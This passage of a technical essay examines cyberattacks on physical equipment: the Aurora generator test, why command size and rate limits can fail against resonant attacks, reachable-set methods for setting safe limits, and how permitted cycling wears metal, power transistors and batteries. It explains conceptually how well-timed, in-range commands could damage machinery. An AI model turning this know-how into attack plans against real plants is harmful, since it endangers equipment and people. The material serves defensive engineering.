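Engineers disagree most about the dedicated relays. In Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora*, the control-system security specialist Joe Weiss argues that a synchronism check will not protect against Aurora, and that only special hardware can disconnect the machine before the first damaging breaker closure. He is right about a check on the generator's breaker alone, but a fast check on every tie breaker should block that closure. Zeller warns that an additional device that can shut down a generator may do so when it shouldn't, and thinks existing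 relays and good security are usually enough. He expects dedicated relays to be most useful at power stations with a single tie to the grid.

EPRI found no completely reliable way to detect separation. It also assumed that the generator's own breaker was already secure, and warned that a capable attacker inside a substation could bypass all of these controls with a piece of wire.

### What the industry did

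NERC first notified the industry on June 21, 2007, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Issues AURORA Alert* (2010), although EPRI gives the date as July 21. The public learned of the test that September, when CNN broadcast the video. Congress held a hearing, and in 2008 Representative Jim Langevin complained, according to SC Magazine, about press leaks, the department's failure to provide enough technical detail and "the industry's half-hearted approach toward mitigation".

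In October 2010 NERC (2010) issued a more detailed recommendation and required companies to report their progress every six months until they finished. By EPRI's count, it applied to nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners. NERC did not prescribe a fix, and a briefing by the transmission company ATC (2011) told owners to use their engineering judgement in drawing up a plan. Power Magazine's *NERC Issues AURORA Vulnerability Guidelines* reported that the supporting technical library was restricted to official use. The restriction kept details from attackers but may also have slowed the response. Four years after the test, EPRI wrote that most utility protection staff knew little about the threat.

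Many in the industry also doubted that the test was realistic. Zeller objects that the Idaho machine lacked vibration switches, an overspeed limit and a working synchronism check. A real intruder would need to know how the local grid was connected, break into its communications, get past the relay's passwords and avoid alerting the operators. The security company Dragos went further in 2019, calling an Aurora-like result "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible" to achieve by direct manipulation. Weiss quotes this in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* and counts the belief that such an attack is "simply too hard" among the misconceptions about Aurora.

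Accidental out-of-phase closings have damaged large machines on real networks, so if an attack is impractical, it must be because it is hard to take control of the right breaker and get past its checks. That difficulty varies from site to site, and there seems to be no public count of how many generators have checks on all their ties. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, wrote in *Aurora vulnerability* (2019) that the weakness still existed. IEEE PSRC's 2024 guide still advises owners to restrict access to their protection designs and remove communications links they don't need.

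## Why can limits on size and speed of change fail to stop resonance?

Limits on the size and speed of commands can fail because a lightly damped machine keeps most of the energy from each push, so small pushes at the right moments add up. Every command can be gentle, unlike in the Aurora test, where a single breaker closing could be violent. Fixed limits can still prevent the damage if they are tight enough, but on such a machine they may then leave too little room for normal control.

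### A carriage on a spring

Consider an invented machine in which an actuator moves one end of a spring and the other end pulls a carriage. Let u be the commanded position of the actuator and x the position of the carriage, both in centimetres from the centre. The carriage obeys the textbook equation for a driven oscillator,

x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = ω²u,

where x′ is its speed and x″ its acceleration. The natural frequency ω is the frequency at which the carriage swings if someone pulls it aside and lets go. The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly friction stops the swinging. Here ω is 1 radian per second, so a full swing takes about 6.3 seconds, and ζ is 0.01, so each half-swing is about 3% smaller than the one before. The control system accepts any command from −1 to 1. The carriage hits its frame and breaks if it moves more than 5 cm from the centre.

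An engineer might test the static bound by holding the command at 1, where the carriage settles at 1 cm. A sudden step from 0 to 1 makes the carriage overshoot to 1.97 cm, and a jump from −1 to 1 takes it no further than 2.94 cm. In these tests, the bound seems to leave a comfortable margin.

If the command is instead a sine wave of size 1 at the natural frequency, the carriage passes 5 cm after about 12 seconds. Without the frame in the way, its swing would grow to 1/(2ζ) = 50 cm. Each half-cycle of the command adds about 1.57 cm to the swing, while damping removes about 3.14% of it, so the two balance when the swing reaches 1.57/0.0314 = 50 cm.

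A square wave, in which the command jumps between 1 and −1 each time the carriage turns round, is worse. Each half-swing adds 2 cm, and the swing would stop growing at about 64 cm. The first three peaks are 1.97, 3.88 and 5.73 cm, so the carriage breaks in less than ten seconds, after the command has reversed only twice.

Blocking only the natural frequency would not solve the problem, because any full-size sine wave within about 10% of it eventually moves this carriage past 5 cm.

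### What to check a static bound against

The useful number is the worst-case peak gain, the largest movement that any series of commands between −1 and 1 can produce. To calculate it, engineers use the impulse response h(t), which is the machine's movement at time t after one very brief push. The peak gain is

∫₀^∞ |h(t)| dt.

*Norms of Signals* and the chapter after it, in Boyd and Barratt's 1991 textbook, explain where the formula comes from. The present position is the sum of the effects of all past commands, and h(t) is the weight of a command sent t seconds ago. To make the sum as large as possible, an attacker sets each command to 1 where its weight will be positive and to −1 where it will be negative. Every effect is then positive, so the formula uses the absolute value of h.

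For a lightly damped oscillator, the integral is about 2/(πζ), or 64 for the carriage, so the square wave is the worst command that the static bound allows. The steady-state gain, which the engineer measured by holding the command at 1, is the same integral without the absolute value. It is only 1 because the positive and negative parts of h nearly cancel.

Boyd and Barratt give a second way to find the peak gain. It equals the total up-and-down travel of the machine after a single step in the command. The carriage travels 1.97 cm up, then 1.91 cm down, then 1.85 cm up, and so on, for a total of 64 cm. An engineer can therefore find the peak gain from a step test, but only by adding up all the swings rather than recording just the highest point.

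In one of the textbook's examples, two controllers for the same plant give almost the same peak after a step, but one has nearly three times the peak gain of the other.

Another common measure, the H-infinity norm, is the largest response to a sine wave. *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers* (Pearson and Boyd, 1987) explains that this norm gives the gain in root-mean-square size, a kind of average, and not in peak size. For the carriage the norm is 50, which underestimates the worst peak by about a fifth.

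Damping greatly affects how far the carriage moves. The table gives the furthest movement, in centimetres, of the same carriage with different amounts of damping, for commands no larger than 1.

| Damping ratio | Single step from rest | Worst sine wave | Worst command of any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 50 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.13 | 1.66 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
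| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The original static bound protects the carriage if the damping ratio is 0.13 or more. With a ratio of 0.01, the bound would have to shrink from 1 to 5/64 to protect the carriage from every possible series of commands, leaving operators only about 8% of the original range.

### Adding a rate limit

A rate limit lets the actuator use its whole range but limits how fast it can move. This helps because fast waves must then be small. A sine wave with amplitude A and angular frequency ω changes at up to Aω per second, so a rate limit R keeps its amplitude to at most R/ω.

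At the carriage's natural frequency, the largest permitted sine wave has size R and produces a swing of 50R. To keep the swing within 5 cm, R must be at most 0.1 cm per second. The actuator then needs at least 20 seconds to move from −1 cm to 1 cm.

A triangular wave does more harm than a sine wave under the same rate limit because it always moves at the maximum permitted speed, whereas a sine wave reaches that speed only as it passes through its middle. The triangular wave's component at the natural frequency is 4/π times as large, or about 27% larger. This lowers the safe rate limit to about 0.079 cm per second, at which a full crossing takes about 25 seconds.

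The attacker can also add a steady offset by centring the wave near 1 instead of 0, which uses up about 1 cm of the 5 cm margin before the swinging begins. The limit must therefore drop to 4/64, or about 0.063 cm per second, and the crossing then takes about 32 seconds. With that limit, no series of permitted commands can break a carriage that starts at rest.

A rate limit can therefore stop resonance, but this one makes the machine much slower than it needs to be. For a single move, a steady ramp lasting one natural period (6.3 seconds) would take the carriage from one side to the other and leave it almost still. Under the safe rate limit, the same move takes five times as long.

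It also weakens the controller's response to disturbances. To cancel a disturbance that swings between −0.5 and 0.5, the command has to swing just as far, which the limit allows only if each cycle lasts at least 50 seconds. If the carriage is already shaking, the controller can apply only a small counter-movement at the natural frequency. *Cyber-Resilience Evaluation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) similarly notes that actuator limits in general restrict both an attacker's influence and the system's ability to recover.

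The slower the vibration, the more a safe rate limit slows the machine. If the carriage had the same damping and margin but vibrated ten times a second, a safe full crossing would take only half a second, which might not matter. At one vibration a minute, it would take about five minutes. A machine with several natural frequencies needs a limit that is safe for all of them.

For real machines, finding the worst case under both limits usually requires a computer. Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai (2005), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Norm of Convolution Systems*, trace the problem to a 1959 paper and compare two ways of solving it. Their example system has a steady-state gain of 1 and a natural frequency of about 7 radians per second. With commands no larger than 1 and a rate limit of 1 per second, the worst-case output is about 1.03. Without the rate limit, the integral above gives about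 1.43, so the rate limit removes nearly all of the excess over the steady-state maximum of 1.

Similarly, Boyd and Barratt's two controllers have about the same worst peaks when the commands are also subject to a rate limit of 1 per second.

### Choosing limits from the danger backwards

Real plants have many commands and quantities that matter, so one peak gain is rarely enough. In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) start with the dangerous states, those outside the plant's safe set, and derive limits that make them unreachable.

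Their method uses the reachable set, which contains every state that a series of permitted commands could bring the plant to. If this set includes none of the states that pose a particular danger, no attacker can cause that danger, whether by sending false commands or by falsifying the sensor readings that a controller responds to.

The exact reachable set is usually too hard to compute, so Kafash and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an oval in any number of dimensions. They start with a measure V of how far the plant is from its normal state, with a weight for each combination of quantities. They then look for weights such that, in every time step,

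V(next) ≤ aV(now) + (1 − a)m,

where m is the number of commands and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term means that the plant keeps at most a fraction a of its earlier deviation, and the second is the most that the permitted commands can add. If V starts at zero, it can never exceed m, so the plant can never leave the ellipsoid V ≤ m. An optimization program finds the smallest ellipsoid of this kind.

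The program can also work in reverse to design new limits, by finding the widest command limits whose ellipsoid contains no dangerous states. The limits need to be wide because limits of zero would also be safe but would make the plant uncontrollable.

In a small example with two commands, the original limits were about 2.8 and 3.2. Excluding one dangerous region reduced them to 2.7 and 2.3, and excluding a second reduced them to 1.3 and 0.9. Each additional excluded region can considerably reduce the range of commands available to the controller.

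The main example is a simulated platoon of three vehicles driving at 60 km/h, one metre apart. Each has an ordinary cruise control that keeps its distance, and a second controller that uses radio messages from the other vehicles. The second controller could originally add or subtract about 1 m/s² of acceleration. When an attacker sent it false data, the vehicles began to oscillate and two crashed. With the calculated safe limits of about 0.2 m/s², the same attack caused no crash, but the platoon took longer to reach the desired speed.

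The guarantee holds for any false command to the second controller, but only if the ordinary cruise control keeps working as modelled. It does not cover an attacker who takes over both.

### Why simple tests can miss the attack

*DARIA* (Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to four vehicles travelling two metres apart at 30 m/s. The attacker controls the extra acceleration of the first and last vehicles and wants the two in the middle to crash.

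| Limit on extra acceleration | Front vehicle brakes and rear one accelerates, both steadily | Commands found by computer search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | Crash within two seconds | Not needed |
| 2.3 m/s² | No crash, even in a longer attack | Crash within eight seconds |
| 1.58 m/s² | No crash possible | No crash possible |

At 2.3 m/s², the successful attack made the rear vehicle accelerate, brake and accelerate again, which sent a growing oscillation through the platoon. The carriage behaved similarly on a smaller scale, where a well-timed series of pushes did harm that a steady push did not. Testing the platoon only with steady acceleration would have suggested that 2.3 m/s² was safe.

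The search can't prove safety either, because it can miss attacks. It can only prove that limits are unsafe, by finding an attack that works within them. If the ellipsoid stays clear of the dangerous states, the plant is safe, but an overlap doesn't prove that the plant is in danger, because the ellipsoid also contains states that the plant can't reach. The results for the platoon don't show whether a limit somewhat above 1.58 m/s² would also be safe.

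The extra space in the ellipsoid can be small or large. *Computing Bounds on L∞-induced Norm for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Abdelraouf, Immanuel and Feron, 2022) compares ellipsoid estimates of the peak gain with exact values. For a system that Abdelraouf and colleagues describe as having low damping, the estimate was 4.63 and the true value 4.31. For one that mixed very fast and very slow responses, the estimate was 10.46 and the true value 3.04. Limits based on that estimate would be more than three times tighter than necessary. They removed nearly all the excess by calculating the first twentieth of a second exactly and using a more flexible shape for the rest.

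For the carriage, the ordinary ellipsoid method gives a peak gain of about 71 instead of 64. Most of the restriction needed to protect it with a static bound therefore comes from its low damping, not from the approximation.

Giraldo and colleagues also studied a process with four connected water tanks and two pumps. To rule out an overflow, they had to reduce each pump's range from 12 volts to about 3 volts, centred on its normal setting. One pump would then always run between 7.1 and 10.1 volts. If this range were fixed in hardware, as they suggest, a hacked controller couldn't widen it, but operators couldn't use the controller to switch the pump off. The minimum speed considered for the Natanz centrifuges had the same drawback.

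They concede that tighter limits can make a plant "sluggish" and won't suit every system. Escudero and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold can even prevent the controller from doing its job. They propose passing the commands through a filter, one of several limits that account for how commands change over time.

### What the calculation leaves out

Both studies assume that the plant is linear, meaning that doubling every command doubles every effect. Real plants are usually close to linear only near one operating point, so the model becomes unreliable when an attack pushes the plant far from that point. Giraldo and colleagues suggest using a separate linear model for each operating point, but leave this for future work.

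Setpoints can also change the damping. *Quantifying Cyber-Vulnerability in Power Electronics Systems via an Impedance-Based Attack Reachable Domain* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small electricity grid with two inverters, the electronic converters that connect sources such as solar panels and batteries. It calculated how far an attacker could shift the grid's two main oscillations towards instability.

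Changing only the inverters' setpoints let the attacker reduce one oscillation's stability margin by 64% and the other's by 43%. Both oscillations still died away, but more slowly, so a limit based on the original damping would have been too loose. When the attacker also changed the inverters' internal control parameters, one oscillation became unstable and grew by itself.

The designer also has to know which states are dangerous. Limits such as a pressure rating or the distance to the next vehicle are easy to specify. A limit is harder to specify if nobody knows that a certain vibration exists, or if no variable in the model represents the part that would break. The twist in a generator shaft, for example, appears only in a model that treats the turbine and generator as separate masses. The method also does not account for wear, so it misses damage that accumulates below any peak limit.

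Later work has mostly tried to keep the plant safe without restricting its commands so heavily. Lin, Chong and Murguia (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Secondary Control for Safety of LTI Systems under Attacks*, secure a few sensors and add a second controller that uses only the readings from those sensors. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) extends the idea to some nonlinear plants. It assumes that attackers can't reach the second controller. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) looks for more resilient ways to implement the controller and tests them on a simulation of four connected tanks.

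### When fixed limits are enough

A static bound on commands does guarantee a limit on the movement of a stable linear machine that starts at rest. If no command exceeds M, the movement never exceeds M times the peak gain. This holds for any attacker and any length of attack, even if nobody detects the attack. If the machine takes several commands at once, the limit is the sum of the largest movements each could cause alone.

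The guarantee is most useful for well-damped machines. With a damping ratio of 0.5, the worst series of commands moves the carriage only about 40% further than a constant command would, so testing the steady state and leaving a reasonable margin is usually enough.

Many slow processes do not resonate. When someone turns up the heater in a simple tank, the temperature rises steadily to its new value without overshooting. The total travel after a step therefore equals the final change, so the peak gain equals the steady-state gain. No pattern of permitted commands can heat the tank more than leaving the heater on full. However, a slow process that overshoots and oscillates can still resonate.

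Wide margins can make up for low damping. If the carriage could move 70 cm before hitting its frame, the original static bound would be enough. A rate limit can also make up for low damping if the machine's lightly damped vibrations are all much faster than its normal movements.

The accuracy of each limit depends on the damping figure used to calculate it. If the carriage's damping ratio were 0.005 instead of 0.01, its peak gain would double to about 127, and both the static bound and the rate limit calculated for it would be too loose. Damping is usually harder to predict than natural frequency, and it can change with wear, load and controller settings, so engineers should base limits on the lowest value they expect.

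Limits on commands can't give this kind of guarantee for a plant that is unstable without active control. Kafash and colleagues note that the set of states such a plant can reach is unbounded, because even a small deviation keeps growing unless the controller corrects it.

Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019), in *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, considered an attacker who controls part of the permitted command range while the defender controls the rest. If the plant's main deviation grows by half each time step, no defence can keep the plant safe once the attacker has more than 40% of the range. With half the range, the attacker can cancel each of the defender's corrections if the attacker sees them in time.

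## How do permitted actions use up the life of equipment?

Permitted actions use up the life of equipment because some kinds of damage are permanent and add up. The carriage on its spring would have swung to a stop unharmed if the pushes had ended in time, but a crack in a metal part remains when the machine stops, and later cycles of stress lengthen it. The crack can grow without resonance, even if no single movement comes close to breaking the part.

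### How repeated stress breaks metal

Fatigue usually begins where stress concentrates, such as at a hole, a sharp corner or a flaw in the metal. Repeated loading starts a tiny crack there and lengthens it until the remaining metal can't carry the load and the part breaks, often suddenly. This can happen at stresses well below the level that would permanently bend the part in one loading, and resting the part doesn't repair the damage.

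To measure fatigue, engineers load identical specimens back and forth, each at a constant stress, and count the cycles until each one breaks. A plot of the results is called an S-N curve, for stress (S) and number of cycles (N). Much of the curve follows a power law,

N = C/Sᵐ,

where S is the stress range, from the lowest stress in the cycle to the highest, and C and m depend on the material and the shape of the part. For welded steel, m is often about 3, and for smooth parts it is usually higher. Doubling the stress range divides the life by 8 if m is 3 and by 32 if m is 5. *FLOAT* (2026), a study of towers for floating wind turbines, uses a curve of this form with a correction for thick plates, which have a lower fatigue strength.

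A hypothetical pressure vessel has a permitted setpoint range of 0 to 10 bar. Its weakest weld can survive 100,000 cycles from 0 to 10 bar and back. At one full cycle a day, the weld lasts about 274 years. At one every ten minutes, it lasts less than two years, although every command stays within the permitted range. The table shows how much longer the weld lasts at the faster pace if the cycles are smaller, with m equal to 4.

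| Pressure range of each cycle | Cycles to failure | Life at one cycle every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bar | 100,000 | 1.9 years |
| 7.5 bar | 316,000 | 6 years |
| 5 bar | 1.6 million | 30 years |
| 2.5 bar | 25.6 million | 487 years |

A rate limit can guarantee a minimum life. For the weld to last 20 years under constant cycling, each full cycle must take at least 105 minutes. Smaller, more frequent cycles would do less damage under the same limit, because halving the range doubles the number of cycles but, by the power law, divides the damage from each by 16. However, the limit would also force operators to take almost an hour to fill or empty the vessel, even if they did so only once a week.

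### The endurance limit and the effect of a steady load

In steel and titanium alloys, the S-N curve flattens at a low stress called the endurance limit, below which the material suffers practically no fatigue. Aluminium and copper have no clear endurance limit. According to *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025), bridge engineers similarly assume that a joint will last indefinitely if its stress range stays below a certain value.

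A static bound can prevent fatigue completely if it keeps the stress on every part below that part's endurance limit, however often the commands change. The designer can meet this condition by using a stronger part instead of a tighter bound.

However, stress cycles below the endurance limit can still cause failure. Specimens have broken below the supposed limit in some very long tests, and corrosion can lower the limit or remove it. The limit also applies only to stress cycles of constant size. If a few larger cycles have already started a crack, cycles below the limit can make the crack grow.

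For this reason, *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) continues the S-N curve below the endurance limit at a shallower slope, so that small cycles still count towards the damage, but with less weight. Hectors and De Waele (2021) reviewed the test results in *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals* and found that even this correction tends to overestimate life when the load varies.

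A steady pull on the part also shortens its life, because it holds the crack open. Engineers often allow for this with the Goodman relation, which converts a cycle with a steady load into an equally harmful cycle without one:

A = a/(1 − s/u).

Here a is the stress amplitude (half the range), s is the mean stress, u is the stress that would pull the part apart, and A is the equivalent amplitude around a mean of zero. For a steel with a strength of 500 megapascals, an amplitude of 100 around a mean of 125 does the same damage as an amplitude of 133 around zero. If m is 4, the mean stress cuts the life to about a third, so the same swing in a setpoint can do more harm near the top of the permitted range than near the bottom.

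### Adding up uneven cycles

Real equipment rarely repeats one identical cycle. To add up the damage from cycles of different sizes, engineers use Miner's rule,

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …,

where n₁ is the number of cycles of one size and N₁ is the number of that size that would break the part. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. If the vessel goes through four full-range cycles and 100 half-range cycles every day, it uses up about 0.01% of its life a day and lasts about 27 years. The half-range cycles do about 60% of the damage because there are so many of them.

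To apply the rule, engineers need to know what counts as a cycle. Suppose the pressure rises from 0 to 10 bar, falls to 4, rises to 7 and falls to 0. The usual method, rainflow counting, examines four successive turning points at a time. If the middle two lie between the outer two, it counts the middle pair as a cycle and removes it. Here, the four points are 10, 4, 7 and 0, so it counts a 3-bar cycle between 4 and 7 and removes those two points. This leaves one cycle from 0 to 10 and back. The small cycle adds less than 1% to the damage.

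The Texas bridge study also lists simpler methods, including simple-range counting, which treats each rise or fall as half a cycle. For the vessel, this method's damage estimate is about a third lower than that from rainflow counting, because it splits the long fall from 10 bar to 0 into smaller pieces.

In rainflow counting, a fall from 7 bar to 0 completes a 10-bar cycle if the vessel was at 10 bar earlier, but only a 7-bar cycle otherwise. A rate limit applies the same way to both cases.

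### How accurate is Miner's rule?

The Texas study calls Miner's rule simple and says it agrees well with past fatigue data. Hectors and De Waele describe it as the universal standard for fatigue design, but report that it often disagrees badly with experiments. Parts tend to break earlier than predicted when large cycles come before small ones, and later when the small ones come first. In tests with random loads, Hectors and De Waele found it "not uncommon" for parts to last a tenth of their predicted life or less.

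The rule fails in these cases because it assigns the same damage to a given cycle regardless of what came before it. In a real part, a large load stretches the metal at the tip of a crack, which changes how the crack responds to later loads. This sometimes slows the crack's growth, so the rule can overestimate the damage as well as underestimate it.

More elaborate rules can reduce the error. One divides the equipment's life into two phases and adds up the damage separately in each. In one comparison, it overestimated life by 12% on average, versus 37% for Miner's rule. Hectors and De Waele found many such alternatives but none in wide use.

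The rule's good record on bridges may not carry over to an attack. Bridge traffic is a fairly consistent mixture of loads, and engineers can check their predictions against decades of experience with it. An attacker or a faulty controller could produce a sequence of loads unlike any the rule has been checked against.

### Thermal cycling in power electronics

Heating and cooling can cause fatigue without any outside force. Motor drives and power converters contain insulated-gate bipolar transistors (IGBTs), electronic switches that carry large currents. In an IGBT module, wires and solder connect silicon chips to layers of metal and ceramic. These materials expand by different amounts when heated, so each temperature swing strains the joints. A drive that repeatedly speeds up and slows down a motor within its limits also heats and cools its own transistors.

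In *Failure analysis and lifetime assessment of IGBT power modules*, Hernes, D'Arco and colleagues (2021) measured how many heating and cooling cycles such modules survive. They heated modules with pulses of current, let them cool, and repeated this until the modules' electrical or thermal resistance had risen enough to count as the end of life. Three of the runs used a current above the modules' rating, and two used a lower current with longer pulses to reach the same temperature.

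| Temperature swing | Current | Length of heating pulse | Cycles to end of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 °C | High | 0.75 s | 0.35 to 0.53 million |
| About 40 °C | High | 0.25 s | 5.6 to 7.7 million |
| About 30 °C | High | 0.15 s | 19 to 29 million |
| About 70 °C | Lower | 4.5 s | 0.10 to 0.15 million |
| About 40 °C | Lower | 1.1 s | 2.3 to 3.2 million |

The high-current runs fit a power law with an exponent of about 4.7, so halving the temperature swing makes a module last about 26 times as many cycles. If a permitted pattern of commands produced a 70 °C swing every ten minutes, the lower-current result would imply a life of two to three years. With a 40 °C swing, the modules would last more than 40 years. These figures are rough because such a pattern would heat the modules for minutes rather than seconds.

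The size of the swing alone isn't enough to predict a module's life. Hernes and colleagues fitted a formula based only on the swing to the high-current runs, and it predicted nearly three times the actual life for the 70 °C run with long pulses. Most modules in that run reached the end of their life through rising thermal resistance, a sign of damaged solder. In the other runs, the main problem was that the wires attached to the chips loosened.

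Junghänel, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Investigation on Isolated Failure Mechanisms in Active Power Cycle Testing*, separated these two kinds of failure by building modules in which only the wires or only the solder was likely to fail. The exponent was 4.4 for the wires and 3.5 for the solder. Both lasted about equally long at temperature swings of about 100 °C, but the solder failed first at smaller swings. Laboratories often test at large swings to save time, so they may be studying mostly the wires when the solder will limit the module's life in service.

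Tests at realistic temperature swings are scarce because they take so long. The 30 °C test by Hernes and colleagues lasted 201 days, and they expected that one at 20 °C could take more than a year. *Power cycling lifetime investigation under low temperature swings and 50 Hz load* (Schwabe, 2021) cites a review of 70 publications, none of which covered swings below 30 °C. Very small swings may do almost no harm to a new module, because its materials can spring back, but earlier studies found that these swings matter more once the solder has begun to fail.

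Miner's rule can overestimate the life of transistors as well as steel. *Lifetime of IGBTs Under Mixed Sequential Power Cycling* (PCIM News Platform, 2026) describes an experiment in which modules went through two alternating temperature swings that should have contributed equally to the damage. Their life was 23% shorter than the rule predicted. That error is much smaller than the worst ones for metals, but the experiment tested only one kind of module and one pair of swings.

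### Slow drift and the price of ten degrees

Slow drift can shorten a machine's life without any cycling, for example by leaving it slightly too hot. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that age insulation, lubricants and seals. Engineers often describe this with the Arrhenius formula,

life ∝ exp(E/kT),

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the ageing depends on temperature.

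As an old rule of thumb, every extra 10 °C halves the life of a motor's winding insulation. Suppose a motor normally runs at 100 °C, where its insulation would last 20 years, and has an alarm at 120 °C. If its temperature drifts to 115 °C and stays there, the insulation lasts only about seven years. The alarm never sounds, and a rate limit has no effect because the change is slow.

Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues describe a much stronger effect in *A Self-Commissioning Edge Computing Method for Data-Driven Anomaly Detection* (2023). They write that lowering the average temperature of IGBT modules by 10 °C could make them last ten times as long. The figure comes from a 2019 test by Zeng and colleagues, in which the temperature swung by 23 to 27 °C about 50 times a second.

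The results of Junghänel and colleagues don't support this as a general rule. They found activation energies of 0.042 electronvolts for the wires and 0.097 for the solder. At these values, a 10 °C rise in average temperature near 100 °C shortens the wires' life by about 3% and the solder's by about 8%. A tenfold change from the same rise would require an activation energy of about 2.8 electronvolts, nearly 30 times the solder's value.

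The two findings can both be true. Junghänel and colleagues used temperature swings of 50 to 130 °C and pulses lasting seconds, and a different mechanism may cause most of the damage when the swings are small and fast. But a designer shouldn't assume that ten degrees always makes a tenfold difference.

In the modules that Junghänel and colleagues tested, a larger temperature swing did far more harm than a higher average temperature. Based on their exponents, increasing the swing from 50 to 60 °C would cut the solder's life by nearly half and the wires' life by more than half. Limiting the maximum temperature wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the swing also grows when the module cools further between pulses.

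### Why batteries wear out

A lithium-ion battery stores energy through a reversible reaction, but side reactions gradually reduce how much it can hold. One forms a thin layer on the negative electrode, which uses up lithium and increases the battery's internal resistance. Another, called plating, deposits metallic lithium on the electrode and can eventually cause a short circuit. Engineers usually consider an electric vehicle's battery worn out when it has lost 20% of its original capacity.

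Four operating conditions have a large effect on this wear:

- **Heat** speeds up the side reactions.
- **A high charge level** makes the layer on the electrode grow faster.
- **Deep discharge** makes each cycle use more of the battery's capacity, and strains the electrodes as they swell and shrink.
- **High current** heats the battery and, during charging, makes plating more likely.

Wear also depends on the order and timing of commands. Suppose two identical batteries each charge from 20% to 90% and discharge back to 20% once a day, at the same power. One charges in the evening and stays at 90% until morning, and the other charges just before it is needed. The first ages faster, although both store and deliver the same energy and stay within the same limits.

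Wear is difficult to include in an automatic controller. *Intraday Battery Dispatch for Hybrid Renewable Energy Assets* (Aung and Ludkovski, 2025) models batteries that smooth the output of wind farms in Texas, with fixed limits on power and a charge level typically kept between 5 and 95%. In the basic model, the controller needs only the time, the wind power and the present charge. Rainflow counting can estimate wear from the depth of each charge and discharge, but it needs the battery's whole charge history. Aung and Ludkovski note that one solution is to add variables that track the cycles and to approximate the cost of the wear.

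The limit on power gives some protection because it restricts how quickly an attacker can cycle a battery. Suppose a grid battery can survive 6,000 full cycles, which would take about 16 years at one a day. If it needs four hours to charge and four to discharge, it can complete at most three cycles a day, so it would last about five and a half years under constant cycling. A battery that charges or discharges in one hour could complete 12 cycles a day and reach 6,000 in 500 days. These estimates ignore the extra heat from faster cycling, which would shorten both batteries' lives.

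### Studies of attacks on batteries

Sripad, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2017) simulated attacks in *Vulnerabilities of Electric Vehicle Battery Packs to Cyberattacks*, using a battery model that others had checked against experiments. They estimated that overcharging could bring a new pack to the end of its life in about 200 days. To overcharge the pack, an attacker first takes over the battery management system and raises the maximum voltage. Like Stuxnet's overspeed run, this attack exceeds a safe limit, and a voltage limit that the attacker couldn't change would prevent it.

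Sripad and colleagues also simulated attacks that stayed within the battery's limits by running accessories such as the air conditioning and lights. These attacks could drain up to 20% of a smaller pack's charge in an hour, but recharging reverses the loss. Repeated use also permanently increased the battery's resistance. They compared this increase between cities and charging habits but did not convert it into a loss of life. The simulation therefore shows that permitted loads can add wear, but not that they can ruin a pack within a year.

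In the model, battery wear increased with temperature, charge level and the total energy drawn. A new pack wore more than an old one under the same load because the layer on its electrode was still thin and grew quickly. In a cracked shaft or a module with damaged solder, by contrast, earlier wear makes later cycles more harmful.

Sripad and colleagues found that battery wear is proportional to the energy drawn. If so, eight discharges of 10% do the same harm as one of 80%, other things being equal. In a battery whose wear rises faster than the depth of discharge, the single 80% discharge does more harm.

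Recent work on grid batteries has concentrated on dangers other than wear. *From Balance to Breach* (Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues, 2025) describes batteries that help keep the grid's frequency steady by following commands from a cloud service. A management system at each site keeps the charge and temperature within bounds. The cloud service divides the work among the batteries, partly to extend their lives, and tries to keep their average charge at about 50 to 60%.

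Öhrström and colleagues simulated attacks on the grid's frequency, not on the batteries' lifespan. But their description suggests how permitted commands could cause wear. If an attacker took control of the cloud service, the local system would still enforce its bounds, but those bounds don't require the batteries to share the work evenly or stay near the middle of their charge range. The extra wear would depend on the type of battery, its cooling and how heavily it was already used, so it can't be estimated from the 2017 results for cars.

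### Why a fixed number of cycles is hard to set

Limiting the number of cycles could reduce this damage, but the right limit is uncertain because even nearly identical equipment wears out at different rates under controlled conditions. In Hernes and colleagues' high-current 70 °C run, the longest-lived module lasted 1.5 times as long as the shortest-lived. Some modules also seemed healthy in a brief electrical test afterwards because their detached wires were still touching the chips.

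Errors in the estimated stress matter even more because of the power law. If the exponent m is 4 and the real stress range is 20% higher than the designer assumed, the part lasts less than half as long. A small misalignment or an unnoticed notch could raise the stress that much. An older part may also have used up much of its life before anyone starts counting load cycles.

Design standards deal with the scatter by using S-N curves well below the average test result. This is sensible when choosing the thickness of a weld, but a similar margin on the number of cycles can interfere with production. Suppose the operators of the pressure vessel fear that its estimated life of 100,000 full cycles is ten times too long, and allow only 10,000. That allowance lasts 27 years at one cycle a day, but less than three years at ten a day, which might be normal for a plant that works in batches. The vessel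 might have lasted 27 years even at ten cycles a day.

Operators must also decide which cycles to count. If they count only full-range cycles, they miss half-range ones, 16 of which do as much damage as one full cycle. If they count every small movement equally, ordinary control uses up the allowance without doing much harm. A wear budget avoids this problem by limiting the estimated damage instead of the number of cycles, but it still depends on the same uncertain estimates of life.

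## Can oscillating loads damage generators on a real grid?

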